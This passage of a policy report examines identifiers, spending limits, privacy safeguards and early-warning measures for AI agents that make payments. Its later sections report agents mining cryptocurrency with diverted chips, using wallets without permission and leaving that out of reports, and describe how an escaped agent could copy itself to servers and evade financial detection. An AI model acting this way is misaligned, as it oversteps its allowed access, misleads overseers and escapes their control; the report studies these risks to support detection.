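Limits on payments without an identifier can work even when nobody recognises the agent. The limit of ten orders an hour described earlier would slow a malfunctioning agent, but it wouldn't control spending very well. An agent working day and night could still place 240 orders a day, and if each cost as much as the toner, it would spend $57,600 daily.

A bank could limit spending by undeclared agents by capping payments without an identifier at $500 a day from each account, whether a person or an agent made them. But the cap would also stop a person from buying a $900 laptop. A less strict version would allow payments over the cap once the customer confirmed them on a phone.

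A universal cap would apply to browser assistants, home-built agents and agents with borrowed card details, as long as they spent from an account at a participating bank. It would have the usual weaknesses of human approval and need exceptions for ordinary programs such as payroll software. The designer could keep using the home-built agent but would have to approve larger purchases in person, which would remove some of the benefit of delegating them. People who don't use agents would face the same interruptions.

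Requiring an identifier only for large payments would burden fewer people. With a threshold of $1,000, the designer's agent could buy paper and ink without an ID but would need one for a $3,000 camera. Here too, the bank may not know which large payments come from agents. It could ask every customer who makes one to state whether an agent is paying. Some would lie, but a false answer could give the bank grounds to close the account, which it wouldn't have if the customer had said nothing.

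### Free identifiers for home-built agents

If services did require identifiers, people without a deployer could use the kind of service that Chan and colleagues suggest, modelled on Let's Encrypt. Let's Encrypt is an organisation that issues certificates, which websites need to offer encrypted web connections (HTTPS).

Let's Encrypt automates the process. The website's software requests a certificate for a domain, and Let's Encrypt sends it a code to publish at a particular place on that domain. If the code appears there, the requester evidently controls the domain, and Let's Encrypt issues the certificate. The software can renew the certificate before it expires without anyone's help.

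The software that runs an agent could generate a pair of keys, request an ID and attach the ID to payments. Chan and colleagues leave the details to future work, and the hardest is deciding what the service would check. An agent on a laptop has no domain to prove control of. If the service checked nothing, one person could collect thousands of IDs, as people have done with entries in ERC-8004, the blockchain registry. A bank could still use such an ID to recognise an agent that returned with the same key, but it couldn't use the ID to work out whom to hold responsible.

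The service could make mass registration harder by requiring a phone number or a verified bank account, but the designer would then give up some anonymity, and people without those things couldn't register. With or without this requirement, money would be the designer's smallest burden. The designer would also have to keep the agent's key safe, and banks might give a free ID less weight than one from a large deployer.

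### How HTTPS spread

HTTPS shows that a voluntary standard can reach almost everyone. According to Google, 30–45% of pages loaded in its Chrome browser used HTTPS in 2015, depending on the type of device, and 95–99% did around 2020. No government required websites in general to switch. Chan and colleagues attribute the change to wide awareness of the security benefits and to pressure from browsers, search engines and other organisations.

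Pressure on websites to encrypt increased in stages. Google began to favour encrypted sites slightly in its search results in 2014. Let's Encrypt began offering free certificates to the public in December 2015, so expense was no longer an excuse. In January 2017 Chrome started to label unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages. By then most website owners had good reason to avoid the warning and could do so at little or no cost.

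HTTPS succeeded partly because a browser can always tell whether a connection uses it, and so can warn about every site that doesn't. A bank can't treat a missing agent identifier the same way, because most payments without one come from people and ordinary software. Identifiers might spread quickly among agents that use a dedicated channel, where a missing one is easy to notice, but the success of HTTPS is weak evidence that they would spread elsewhere.

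HTTPS also spread partly because its certificates verify so little. A Let's Encrypt certificate confirms only that its holder controls a domain, so fraudulent sites can get one too. An agent identifier that was just as easy to obtain could become nearly universal among declared agents while revealing almost nothing about their conduct.

Card networks are the closest equivalent in payments to browser makers, because a few companies set rules for many banks and shops. In October 2015 the major networks changed their US rules so that the cost of some card fraud fell on whichever side, shop or issuer, had not adopted chip technology. They could offer shops similar protection from fraud costs on purchases by declared agents. Shops would then have a financial reason to prefer those agents, though the protection would not cover stablecoin payments.

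### The Travel Rule's uneven adoption

The Travel Rule is a closer precedent for information that must accompany a payment. It requires financial firms to send details of the sender and recipient along with a transfer. US banks have followed a version since 1996. In 2019 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, extended its version to crypto exchanges and similar firms.

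Countries have adopted the crypto rule slowly. In June 2025, FATF reported that 85 of 117 jurisdictions (73%) had passed the necessary laws, excluding those that prohibit crypto firms or plan to. A year earlier, the figure was 65 of 94 (69%). More than half of the 85 had taken no supervisory or enforcement action focused on the rule. Six years after FATF set the standard, many crypto firms therefore had either no legal duty to send the information or little reason to fear punishment for leaving it out.

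The gaps also affect firms that comply. An exchange in a country with the rule may have to send a customer's details to an exchange in a country without it, and the receiving exchange may have no system for accepting them. People in the industry call this the *sunrise problem*, because the rule takes effect at different times in different countries. The sending exchange then has to refuse the transfer, find another way to send the details or accept that they won't arrive. A bank that passed an agent's ID to a foreign bank with no field for it would face a similar choice.

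Agent identifiers would probably be harder to introduce than the Travel Rule. The rule requires crypto exchanges to pass on information that they generally already hold from their KYC checks, but a bank with an undeclared agent among its customers has no identifier to pass on. National laws also back the Travel Rule, and an international body publicly criticises countries that fall behind, while agent identifiers so far rely mainly on voluntary frameworks.

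The Travel Rule also applies only to firms, not to private wallets. If the designer's agent pays from its own stablecoin wallet directly to the seller's, no exchange takes part, so nobody has to send any details. An identifier requirement modelled on the rule would have the same gap, and would miss home-built agents that pay this way whether or not their owners had anything to hide.

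## Privacy, surveillance and control over access

People with nothing to hide may still object to an agent identifier, because a record of what their agent buys also shows what they do. The office agent's orders reveal little more than how fast a firm uses toner, but an agent that also books train tickets, orders medicine and pays membership fees leaves a fairly complete description of its principal.

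### A month of purchases

Suppose the office manager uses a personal agent at home that sends the same identifier, "homehelper-2:5d09", to every seller. In June the agent makes six purchases.

| Date | Seller | Purchase |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Pharmacy | Blood-sugar test strips, $28 |
| 5 June | Bookshop | A guide to employment law, $22 |
| 11 June | Railway | Return ticket to a city 200 miles away, $64 |
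| 11 June | Print shop in that city | Ten copies of a CV, $6 |
| 19 June | Trade union | First month's dues, $18 |
| 26 June | Estate agent in that city | Deposit on a flat, $300 |

Each seller learns one fact, but a company that bought all six records and sorted them by identifier could guess that the manager has diabetes, is in a dispute at work and plans to move. The company might then be able to sell that information to the manager's employer.

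Advertisers already do something similar with *cookies*, small files that websites store in a visitor's browser. A company with adverts on many sites can read its cookie on each of them and build a browsing history. Chan and colleagues make this comparison in *IDs for AI Systems* and point out that an ID can allow such tracking without containing anything about its user, because the companies that receive it can keep their own notes. They worry that even political campaigns could then try to influence a particular person's agent.

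If the manager pays for everything with one card, the bank already has most of this list, though not the items. The identifier would give sellers that view too. It could also undo some recent progress on privacy from card networks issuing a different substitute card number for each shop. Two shops that compare records can't match a customer by those numbers, but they could match the customer by the identifier if both had received "homehelper-2:5d09".

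Leaving the manager's name out of the identifier offers only limited protection. In *Unique in the shopping mall* (2015), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues examined three months of card records for 1.1 million people, with the names removed. The day and shop of four purchases were enough to single out 90% of the people. A colleague who remembered four of the manager's shopping trips could probably find the right identifier in a leaked database and then read everything else recorded under it.

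The manager could avoid all this by buying the test strips in person. That is a reasonable answer while agents are a convenience, but a weaker one if most people come to shop through them.

### Breaches, demands and rankings

Somebody has to keep a list connecting "homehelper-2:5d09" to the manager's account, or the identifier can't be used to hold anyone responsible. The deployer is the obvious choice. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that thieves could steal such a list and that an overreaching government could demand it. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, they add that a thief with an agent's activity records could pick out wealthy users, see which websites their agents visit often, and plant hidden instructions there to steal from those users.

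The broadest concession is in *Visibility into AI Agents*, where Chan and colleagues write that if agents take over many human activities, information about the agents might be "tantamount to information about the users". They also expect agents to be easier to watch than people, because the deployer sees everything in one place. If the manager hadn't used an agent, an investigator would have to approach the bank and then six sellers to reconstruct the June purchases. With the agent, one demand to the deployer could produce the purchases, the searches that led to them and the manager's reasons for making them. European data protection law may treat such logs as personal data, which would limit how companies use them but wouldn't prevent every lawful demand for them.

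Services might also start to rank people by their agents' records. For example, a bank might find that agents active at three in the morning commit more fraud, and begin refusing such agents, including those of night-shift nurses. *IDs for AI Systems* warns of this kind of unfairness and compares it to the way abusive-language filters wrongly flag African American English.

Civil liberties groups have made similar arguments about people's documents and bank records, rather than about agents. In June 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and dozens of other organisations and experts signed *No Phone Home*, a statement on digital identity documents. It opposes any system in which the issuer of an ID can learn when and where the holder uses it. An agent registry that shops consulted at every purchase would have the same flaw. Payment providers could avoid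 it by checking stored copies of the registry's records, but they might then accept a mandate that had been cancelled since the copy was made.

Critics of financial surveillance in the United States start from *United States v. Miller* (1976), in which the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, doesn't protect records that customers have shared with their bank. Congress added some protection by statute two years later. Hester Peirce, a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), criticised the court's reasoning in a 2025 speech, *Peanut Butter & Watermelon*, and argued that people should be able to transfer money privately. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the court did require a warrant for long-term records of a phone's location, even though the phone company held them. An agent's log is a business record like a bank statement,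 but it can reveal as much about someone's daily life as those location records.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

American regulators already have a database that follows customers from one financial firm to another. The Consolidated Audit Trail, or CAT, grew out of the "flash crash" of 2010, when a leading US share index fell about 9% in under an hour, according to CFO Brew's *SEC eliminates collection of names, addresses from Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). Regulators tracing an order then had to piece together incompatible records from exchanges and brokers. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build a single system.

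The CAT covers orders for American shares and listed options. Brokers and exchanges report each time they receive an order, pass it on, change it, cancel it or carry it out, and software links these events into a history of each order. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the 2016 plan anticipated about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system took in 154 trillion in 2024. The SEC had expected running costs of about $55.8 million a year. The exchanges initially budgeted more than $248 million for 2025 and, after some cost cuts, about $156 million for 2026.

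The longest dispute has been over personal data. SIFMA, which represents securities firms, warned for a decade that the database was a "ripe target for cyber criminals". The American Securities Association, another industry group, argued that collecting personal data in it violated the Fourth Amendment. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, a legal group that opposes the growth of regulators' powers, sued on behalf of investors in 2024, and in February 2026 the court put the case on hold until July. The industry groups also had a financial motive, since their members help pay for the system. But regulators conceded much of what the critics wanted.

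| Date | Change to the CAT |
|---|---|
| 2016 | The approved plan requires names, addresses, dates of birth, social security numbers and account numbers |
| March 2020 | The SEC drops social security numbers, account numbers and full dates of birth |
| February 2025 | It drops the names, addresses and birth years of American individuals |
| January 2026 | It extends this to foreigners and companies, and orders the deletion of customer data already stored |
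| March 2026 | It cuts storage and processing to save money |
| November 2026 | It proposes to run the system itself |

The March changes included deleting data more than three years old, according to Markets Media's *SEC Deletes CAT Data Older than Three Years* (2026). XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026) adds that the SEC limited functions that regulators rarely used.

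Regulators can still follow one customer across several brokers because they kept a coded customer ID. The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) explains how the system creates it. The broker converts the customer's social security number into another number and sends only the result. A separate part of the CAT converts that result again to produce the ID, which the broker never sees. The same social security number always produces the same ID, so one person's orders through three brokers all carry it. A regulator who wants the customer's name has to ask a broker for it.

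There are fewer than a billion possible social security numbers, so someone who stole the secrets behind both conversions could break the code by running every number through them and matching the results. Removing the names has also moved some of the risk to an older system for requesting customer details from brokers, which regulators now rely on more. Brokers have ten business days to reply, and one industry group told the SEC that a single reply could contain tens or hundreds of thousands of social security numbers in readable form.

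A similar arrangement for payments would solve a problem that made the reporting thresholds discussed earlier ineffective. If an agent spread $6,000 of server costs over three banks, a coded ID would let a regulator add up the payments without holding a central list of names. The volume would be manageable, since Visa's 281 billion transactions in its 2026 financial year are less than 0.2% of the events the CAT recorded in 2024.

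But the code would have to be based on something stable, such as the principal's tax number, because agents have no equivalent of a social security number. It would then be linked to everything the principal bought, even in person, unless banks could separate out the payments that agents made. Americans objected strongly to a database of share orders, which reveals how people invest, and they would have better reasons to object to a database of purchases, which can reveal people's health, politics and movements.

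The November proposal shifts the argument from what the database contains to who owns it. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that the SEC would take over the database from 29 exchanges and associations, fund it with money from Congress and collect substantially the same trading data. The public can comment until 25 January 2027. SIFMA supports the plan, according to Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026), but it may not satisfy investors who worry about government surveillance. In April the SEC asked what controls would stop its own staff, or those of the exchanges, from using the CAT to target someone out of "personal, competitive, or political animus".

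### Ways to hide part of the record

GLEIF argues that a payment can be verifiable without being visible. The bank needs to be sure that the agent has authority to pay, but that doesn't mean every company handling the payment should see the details. Several techniques build on this idea, and they differ in how far they let anyone track an agent across institutions.

An intermediary can hold the manager's name and release it only on a lawful request. Sellers don't see the name, but they see the same identifier each time, so they can still pool their records. Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to ask for the name and on what grounds. Little prevents anyone who obtains the name from passing it on. *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests giving each party the least it needs: totals for most purposes, records without names for some, and identifiable records only when an investigator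 shows a compelling need.

With **selective disclosure**, the agent reveals some facts from a signed credential and withholds others. GLEIF mentions proofs that a spending limit is sufficient without revealing the limit itself, so a shop could learn that the office agent may spend $240 without learning that its limit is $500. But an ordinary digital signature is practically unique, so if the agent shows the same signed credential to two shops, they can still recognise it as easily as an identifier.

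**Changing identifiers** between sellers prevents that. The deployer could give the pharmacy one identifier and the railway another, and keep a private table that connects them. The sellers would have no shared identifier to compare, and an investigator could still ask the deployer for the table. But a bank that noticed a strange server payment could no longer warn other banks by quoting the agent's identifier. It would have to go through the deployer, which might be slow, bankrupt or dishonest.

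**Zero-knowledge proofs** can remove the deployer's table as well. In one common design, the agent's software holds a secret number that it has registered in coded form. To deal with a shop, it computes a tag from the secret and the shop's name:

tag = H(secret, shop)

Here H is a hash function, which always gives the same output for the same input but is impractical to reverse. The software then proves that the tag came from some registered secret, without revealing which one. The pharmacy sees the same tag on every visit, so it can block a faulty agent. The railway sees a different tag, and nobody without the secret can connect the two. The choice of input determines who can follow the agent and for how long. If the designer replaces the shop's name with the month, every seller sees the same tag throughout June and a new one in July.

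The agent could also send two tags, one that differs from shop to shop and another that is the same for every bank. Sellers couldn't combine their records to work out what the manager bought in June, while banks could still share information about a suspicious agent. This is probably the best compromise for payments, but it makes the banks' shared records a more attractive target, and it doesn't help with stablecoin payments that involve no bank.

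For stablecoins, GLEIF describes two projects, zERC20 and Curvy, that use one-time addresses to hide links between payments on a public ledger. People from both projects contributed to GLEIF's paper, which may explain its favourable account of them. A planned version of zERC20 will include *view keys*. After a valid legal request, the operator will be able to give an investigator a key that opens one account's complete history, without the account holder's consent and without exposing other accounts. This would help an investigator who already suspected a particular account, but not one who wanted to search all accounts for an agent that was quietly buying servers.

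**Personhood credentials** let people prove they are real without revealing who they are. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues set out the idea in *Personhood credentials* (2024). An issuer gives each person at most one credential, and neither the issuer nor the services that accept it can trace people from one service to another. If people let their agents present this proof, a shop could limit each person to, say, ten orders an hour, however many agents that person ran. This would make registering free identifiers in bulk less useful.

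However, as Chan and colleagues observe, proof of personhood identifies a unique human but not the AI system that is acting. It doesn't suit the office agent, whose principal is a firm. People could also sell or lend their credentials, and a misaligned agent with some money could buy them.

| Technique | Can sellers pool an agent's purchases? | Can anyone follow the agent across institutions? |
|---|---|---|
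| **Name held by an intermediary** | Yes | Yes, by the unchanged identifier |
| **Selective disclosure** | Yes, if the agent reuses an ordinary signature | Yes, on the same condition |
| **A new identifier for each seller** | Not by identifier | Only with the deployer's help |
| **Zero-knowledge tag for each seller** | Not by tag | No, unless banks receive a common tag |
| **View key** | No | One account at a time, after a legal request |
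| **Personhood credential** | No | No, by design |

All of these techniques hide only the identifier. If the agent has the test strips and the employment guide sent to the same address, the pharmacy and the bookshop can still use the address to match the two orders. The techniques protect purchases of data, software and computing time much better, because these don't need a delivery address. An investigator of a misaligned agent would also most want to trace these purchases.

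Collecting less information is a simpler way to protect privacy than hiding what has been collected. Besides limiting identifiers to high-risk services, Chan and colleagues suggest prioritizing them for businesses' use of agents over personal use. The manager's agent could then order test strips without an identifier, while the firm's agent would need one to rent a server. However, a misaligned personal agent could also rent a server without an identifier unless the rule for servers covered everyone.

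### The power to refuse an agent

A system can protect privacy and still give a few companies a lot of power. A zero-knowledge proof might let an agent pay without Visa learning what it bought, but Visa could still refuse to list the agent's public key. If most shops turned away unlisted agents, that decision would shut the agent out of much of the economy.

Payment companies have used this sort of power before. In December 2010, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, which had published secret American diplomatic cables, without a court order requiring them to stop. In July 2025 the game shop Steam removed some adult titles after pressure from payment companies. Mastercard denied requiring any such restriction. Steam's owner, Valve, replied that Mastercard had never contacted it directly, but that Valve's payment processors had cited a Mastercard rule. If shops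 began to refuse an AI agent, its developer might find it just as hard to establish who had made the decision.

Stablecoins have offered a way around the card networks, but that may not last. GLEIF cites June 2026 reports that Stripe, Visa and Mastercard were working on a joint stablecoin platform. It says such consolidation reduces fragmentation but raises questions about concentration.

Large deployers would also gain power if services accepted only agents from certified deployers. Chan and colleagues warn that users might then have to accept a deployer that logs far more than it needs to, or whose agents work badly in a language with little training data. Running their own agents would help users little if agents with IDs came to deal only with each other.

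Governments could order any of these companies to exclude agents, as they would under Denton's reversible emergency powers. In February 2022, Canada's government used emergency powers to have banks freeze about 280 accounts connected with protests by truck drivers, without a court order. The banks released most of them within days. Almost two years later, a federal court ruled that the government had acted unreasonably and violated the right against unreasonable search. Freezing an agent is milder than freezing a person's account, but the difference is smaller for a business that relies on agents to order its stock and pay its suppliers.

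Someone must be able to refuse agents access, because identifying a dangerous agent is of little use if nobody can stop it. If Ant, Mastercard and Visa each decided separately, a deployer would be protected from a single company's veto, but a dangerous agent refused by one network could try the others.

Chan and colleagues propose a softer alternative to making services reject agents that don't comply. The law could have courts count compliance in the user's favour when they decide who pays for harm. This would leave more choice to people who run their own agents, but it would put little pressure on anyone who didn't expect to be caught.

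Networks could also publish their reasons for excluding an agent and offer its deployer a quick appeal. Card networks already run formal procedures for disputes between banks, so this wouldn't be a great burden. It is harder to decide whether the agent should keep its access during the appeal. If it does, it can go on renting servers until someone rules against it, but if it loses access at once, an honest deployer could lose its customers before anyone hears its case.

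## Which measures would give early warning of a misaligned agent

Someone has to notice a dangerous agent before anyone can refuse it. *Financial early warning* means noticing in time to act, from payment data, that a misaligned agent is gathering or spending money. Most of the proposals are meant instead to prevent fraud, catch errors and settle who pays when a purchase goes wrong. According to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), for example, AP2 creates records that can show what information each participant received in a disputed transaction, but it doesn't help when an agent buys something its user didn't approve.

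The two main exceptions are Denton, who mentions misaligned agents that spend beyond their users' authority, and Chan and colleagues, who would have deployers flag agents that gain significant influence. But a measure meant for disputes might also give early warning of a misaligned agent, so each measure is worth testing for that purpose.

### Five tests

Suppose the office agent rents a $50 server at 10 a.m. and needs an hour to copy itself there. A measure would have to pass five tests to give early warning.

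1. **Coverage.** Does the measure apply to this agent? An identifier scheme doesn't if the agent pays with an employee's card details.
2. **Reach.** Does the information get to someone who can stop the agent? The deployer can pause it, the bank can refuse the payment and the cloud company can shut down the server. An auditor who opens the log in December can do none of these.
3. **Time.** Does the information arrive soon enough? A warning at half past ten could prevent the copy. By the next morning, the copy may have moved to another server.
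4. **Connection.** Can someone put together what the agent did at different firms? One bank might see the $50 server, and another might see a transfer to a crypto exchange.
5. **Control.** Does the measure show whether the principal still directs the agent? A valid signature on the $50 payment doesn't.

The control test matters much less for fraud, where a bank wants to know whether its customer authorised the payment. The firm in this example did authorise its agent to spend money on servers for the website, so to detect a misaligned agent, the bank would also need to know whether anyone at the firm still decides what the servers are for.

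### Agents that took or spent money without approval

Operator's egg order is one of several documented cases in which an agent obtained or spent money without approval. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper on training a coding agent called ROME, reports the case closest to a misaligned agent gathering money. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the researchers' training servers. They included attempts to reach internal systems and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn new coins by doing calculations for a blockchain.

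The researchers first suspected a break-in or a badly configured server. But the alerts kept returning at irregular times over several training runs. The researchers compared the alert times with the agent's logs and found that the agent itself had started the programs responsible. It hadn't been instructed to do this, and its tasks didn't require it. The agent had diverted chips meant for its own training to cryptocurrency mining. It had also once opened a connection to an outside computer, which could have let someone bypass the firewall and send commands back in.

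No bank or seller was involved, so payment data couldn't have given the first warning. The researchers found the cause by comparing the agent's own log with a record the agent didn't control. A bank and a deployer could compare payment records with the agent's log in the same way, but only if the agent made payments.

In June 2026, an internal research model at OpenAI spent tokens that it had no permission to use. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) explains that the model was working on a crypto trading app and needed to pay fees to test it on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. After failing to get free tokens, it turned to wallets that already held some. The tokens had little real value, and the model seems to have wanted them only to finish its task. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026)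 adds that the model left the spending out of its report. Anyone relying on that report would have missed the payment, although Sepolia's public ledger recorded it.

A more expensive case seems to have been a simple malfunction. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells it from a report by Google Cloud and the security company Mandiant. An accounting agent at a financial firm found a corrupted ledger entry and kept trying to repair it. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid requests to other software and ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges. Cloud companies usually bill later, so the firm's bank would probably have seen nothing unusual until the invoice arrived.

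Other reports are harder to interpret. *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, describes a shopper who wanted an agent only to find a replacement for a returned swimsuit. The agent ordered one with refund money and skipped the usual confirmation. *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* (Bonk, 2026) cites sources at several banks who said that agents had acted independently of their users' instructions. Some of those agents may have been misaligned, but others may just have misunderstood their users.

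### Financial traces of an agent out of control

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) asked in *Signals in the Noise* how outsiders could detect an AI system that had escaped human control. They interviewed 14 specialists and considered the methods of *open-source intelligence*, which relies on information available without covert access. When they published the paper in June, they knew of no confirmed case to test their ideas on.

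Bollinger and colleagues describe two kinds of agent. One escapes from its developer and gathers resources. It might leave financial traces such as unusual cloud bills, purchases of access to AI models, and crypto wallets whose activity doesn't fit human patterns. In their example, the agent earns cryptocurrency by reporting software flaws to companies that offer rewards for them. The other works inside an institution that has given it access, and gradually departs from what the institution wants. It leaves fewer suspicious payments because the institution covers its costs and has authorised its spending. To detect this kind, they suggest looking for gradual changes in procurement and budgets, such as purchases shifting to fewer suppliers.

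Financial data has only a supporting role in their plan. They rank 12 traces that investigators could look for, none of which are payment records from banks, card networks or blockchains. The closest is an institution's procurement and budget records, which they rate as easy to collect but only moderately informative. One of their interviewees thought the most reliable method was to watch network traffic to the few companies that run the most advanced models, since an agent that depends on such a model has to contact one of them for every step of its reasoning.

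An escaped agent might also spend too little to attract attention. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent could produce five million tokens (words or parts of words) a day for about $75, or $2,250 over 30 days. If a bank reported spending on computing above $5,000 a month, as in the earlier example based on futures markets, it would not report this agent even if the agent made every payment from one account.

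Bollinger and colleagues point out that an agent could get computing power without paying, by breaking into other people's computers or by misusing computing power it already had, as ROME did. They say the literature on agents' financial capabilities is limited and want dedicated research into which financial signals investigators could detect. One interviewee warned that analysts might overestimate what blockchain data reveals about a particular agent.

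### The measures in four cases

How much warning the measures would give depends on the agent. The table rates them for a declared agent that malfunctions, a declared agent that nobody supervises any longer, an agent that uses a person's credentials, and an agent that someone runs without a deployer. No published work appears to grade the measures this way, so the ratings are this report's own analysis, though some draw on points made by Chan and colleagues or Bollinger and colleagues.

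| | Declared agent malfunctions | Declared agent has no supervision | Agent uses a person's credentials | Agent has no deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Identifiers** | Good: show which copy to stop | Weak: the payments look normal | None | None, unless the owner adds one |
| **Mandates** | Partial: block overspending but may alert nobody | Partial: expire unless someone renews them | None | None, if sellers don't ask for one |
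| **KYA** | Partial: could reveal a fault across many banks | Weak: helps only if the agent's conduct changes | None, though KYC identifies the account holder | Weak: the owner may never apply |
| **Registries** | Weak: help only after someone has noticed | Partial, if the registry asks principals to confirm | None | Partial, if wallet registration is compulsory |
| **Logs and live monitoring** | Good: can stop the agent within minutes | Partial: useful if somebody reads the log | Partial: a deployer may have a log, but the bank doesn't know whom to ask | None, unless the owner keeps a log and shares it |
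| **Agent channels** | Good: a flood of orders stands out | Weak: the agent looks like a good customer | Indirect: software stands out more on pages for people | Indirect, for the same reason |

**A malfunctioning agent** is the easiest to notice because it doesn't hide, and its identifier shows people whom to contact. A regulator that received complaints could also use the identifier to look up the agent's card and ask its deployer to investigate.

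Some faults are visible only when many agents act at once. One agent that moves money quickly between accounts may be harmless, but thousands could overload a server or disturb a market. Chan and colleagues suggest that a monitoring system could use identifiers to track such groups and raise an alarm when their combined activity passes a threshold. KYA monitoring could do something similar across banks if card networks shared their findings quickly. A single shop would see only its own part of the problem, but if it had an agent channel, it could at least stop the flood of orders there.

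Live monitoring has the advantage of speed. The accounting agent spent more than $800 a minute on average, so a monitor with a $1,000 limit could have stopped it in little more than a minute. Looking the agent up in a registry and phoning its owner might have taken longer than the whole incident. A mandate can also block a payment immediately, but AP2 doesn't require anyone to tell the principal, so a mandate doesn't ensure that the warning reaches them.

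**An unsupervised agent** can comply with every measure. Suppose the office manager leaves the firm and nobody takes over the agent. Its identifier is still genuine, its certificate is valid and the registry names a real company. These measures show only that someone once took responsibility for the agent. Mandates do somewhat better because they expire. If nobody renews a 30-day mandate, the agent's payments under it will stop within a month.

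Supervision can also weaken while the manager is still there. Bollinger and colleagues found that people tend to check agents less carefully as the agents prove useful, and to lose track of what the agents have done. They argue that detecting this would require monitoring how people respond to the agent as well as how the agent behaves. A manager who renews every mandate without reading it would look the same to the wallet company as one who reads each mandate carefully.

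**An agent with a person's credentials** is not covered by identifiers, mandates, KYA or registries. If it is a commercial product, such as an assistant in a browser, its deployer may have a log of the purchase. But the bank could request that log only if it knew that an agent was involved, and which one. If the bank does suspect an agent, it can at least call the verified customer, and it may be able to remove the agent from the account.

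**An agent without a deployer** has no company behind it to add an identifier, keep a log or switch it off. If it pays in stablecoins, its payments are easier to connect on the public ledger than in any bank's records, because anyone can see all the payments from one address. But people may not know whose address it is, and few of them could act on what they see. The token's issuer could freeze the balance, or a seller could refuse the payment, if someone gave them a reason to.

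Bollinger and colleagues note that complaints from people who have dealt with a misaligned agent may be the only outside evidence of it. But existing AI incident databases depend on a person noticing something odd and reporting it, and no government or company is obliged to investigate.

### When the principal cannot confirm a payment

One new warning sign the measures could provide is a registered agent whose principal can't confirm what it has been doing. The published proposals don't describe this as a warning sign.

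Suppose the office agent has its own card, and the bank contacts the manager whenever the agent tries to pay a new kind of seller. The bank holds the $50 server payment and asks whether the firm requested it. If the manager says no, the agent may be faulty, compromised or misaligned. If nobody replies, the agent may have no supervisor. In either case, the bank can refuse the payment or lower the agent's spending limit without freezing the firm's account.

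Many American banks already offer something like this for cheques, called *positive pay*. A company sends its bank a list of the cheques it has written, and the bank asks the company about any cheque it receives that doesn't match the list.

- **Separate payments.** The bank has to know which payments the agent made, from an identifier or a card number that only the agent uses.
- **A current contact.** The bank or registry needs the name of someone responsible at the firm, and of someone else to try if that person has left.
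- **A reply the agent can't give.** A fingerprint on the manager's phone would be safer than an email.
- **Enough detail.** A manager who sees "cloud services, $50" may assume that the payment is for the website. A list of the servers the agent has rented, with the date and stated purpose of each, would be harder to approve by mistake.
- **A rule for silence.** The bank and the firm have to agree in advance how long the bank will wait and what it will do then.

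The bank could also check whether the manager was paying attention by occasionally including an invented payment in the list, much as Reid and colleagues would test human reviewers. If the manager confirmed it, the firm would learn, before a real problem arose, that its supervision had failed.

This approach passes the control test better than any of the measures alone. It can also connect payments at different banks without a central database, because the principal is entitled to see all of them. If an agent spread its server costs over three banks, as in the earlier example, the firm could notice the total by combining its three statements.

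But the principal can still be wrong. A misaligned agent might persuade the manager that the website needs another server, and the manager would confirm the payment in good faith. A manager who had secretly told the agent to copy itself would also confirm the payment, though in that case the agent would be doing what its user wanted.

### When an identifier is missing where agents normally have one

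The other warning sign is activity that seems to come from software but has no identifier, in a setting where agents usually have one. This could reveal agents with no registered principal who could be asked about their activity.

How useful a missing identifier is as a warning sign depends on how many honest agents have identifiers. Suppose 1,000 agents rent servers from a cloud company in a month. If 980 of them have identifiers, the company's staff can look into the other 20. If only 300 have them, the staff would have to look into 700, nearly all of them innocent.

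At present, a missing identifier means very little, since only one of the 30 agents in the 2025 index signed its web requests. Three things would have to change before a seller could treat a missing identifier as suspicious. Agents would need a good reason to declare themselves, which they won't have if shops use identifiers to block them. Ordinary programs would need their own label, so that software that rents extra servers when a website is busy doesn't look like an undeclared agent. And identifiers would have to be hard to borrow or obtain in bulk, or a misaligned agent could get one.

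Those conditions are more realistic for some sellers than for the whole economy. Cloud companies and companies that sell access to AI models would be the best places to start. Most of their customers already use interfaces designed for programs, so few people would have to prove that they were human. An agent trying to keep itself running also needs what these companies sell, so the same effort would achieve much more there than at a shop that sells toner.

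The two warning signs would complement each other, because an agent that avoided one would be more likely to trigger the other. Suppose the office agent's copy is now running on the $50 server and has earned its own stablecoins. To rent a second server as a declared agent, it would have to name a principal, and the firm wouldn't recognise the payment. If it didn't declare itself, it would stand out among the cloud company's other customers. It could still use a borrowed identifier, find a less careful seller or break into a computer without paying.

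Both signs would produce false alarms, for instance when a manager is on holiday or a harmless program has no label. Specialists told Bollinger and colleagues that agents are also hard to recognise by their behaviour, because they can imitate human timing and use the same browsers and devices as people.

A cloud company that found a suspicious agent would need a way to warn other sellers and the banks. Bollinger and colleagues suggest that cloud and model companies share signs of unusual activity with independent monitors, through groups like those that financial firms use to exchange fraud warnings. Members could describe a suspicious pattern without handing over their customers' data. Banks and card networks could also join and share what they knew about payments. Bollinger and colleagues think companies are more likely to accept a voluntary scheme than governments are to impose one, but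 the financial groups took years to attract enough members to be useful.
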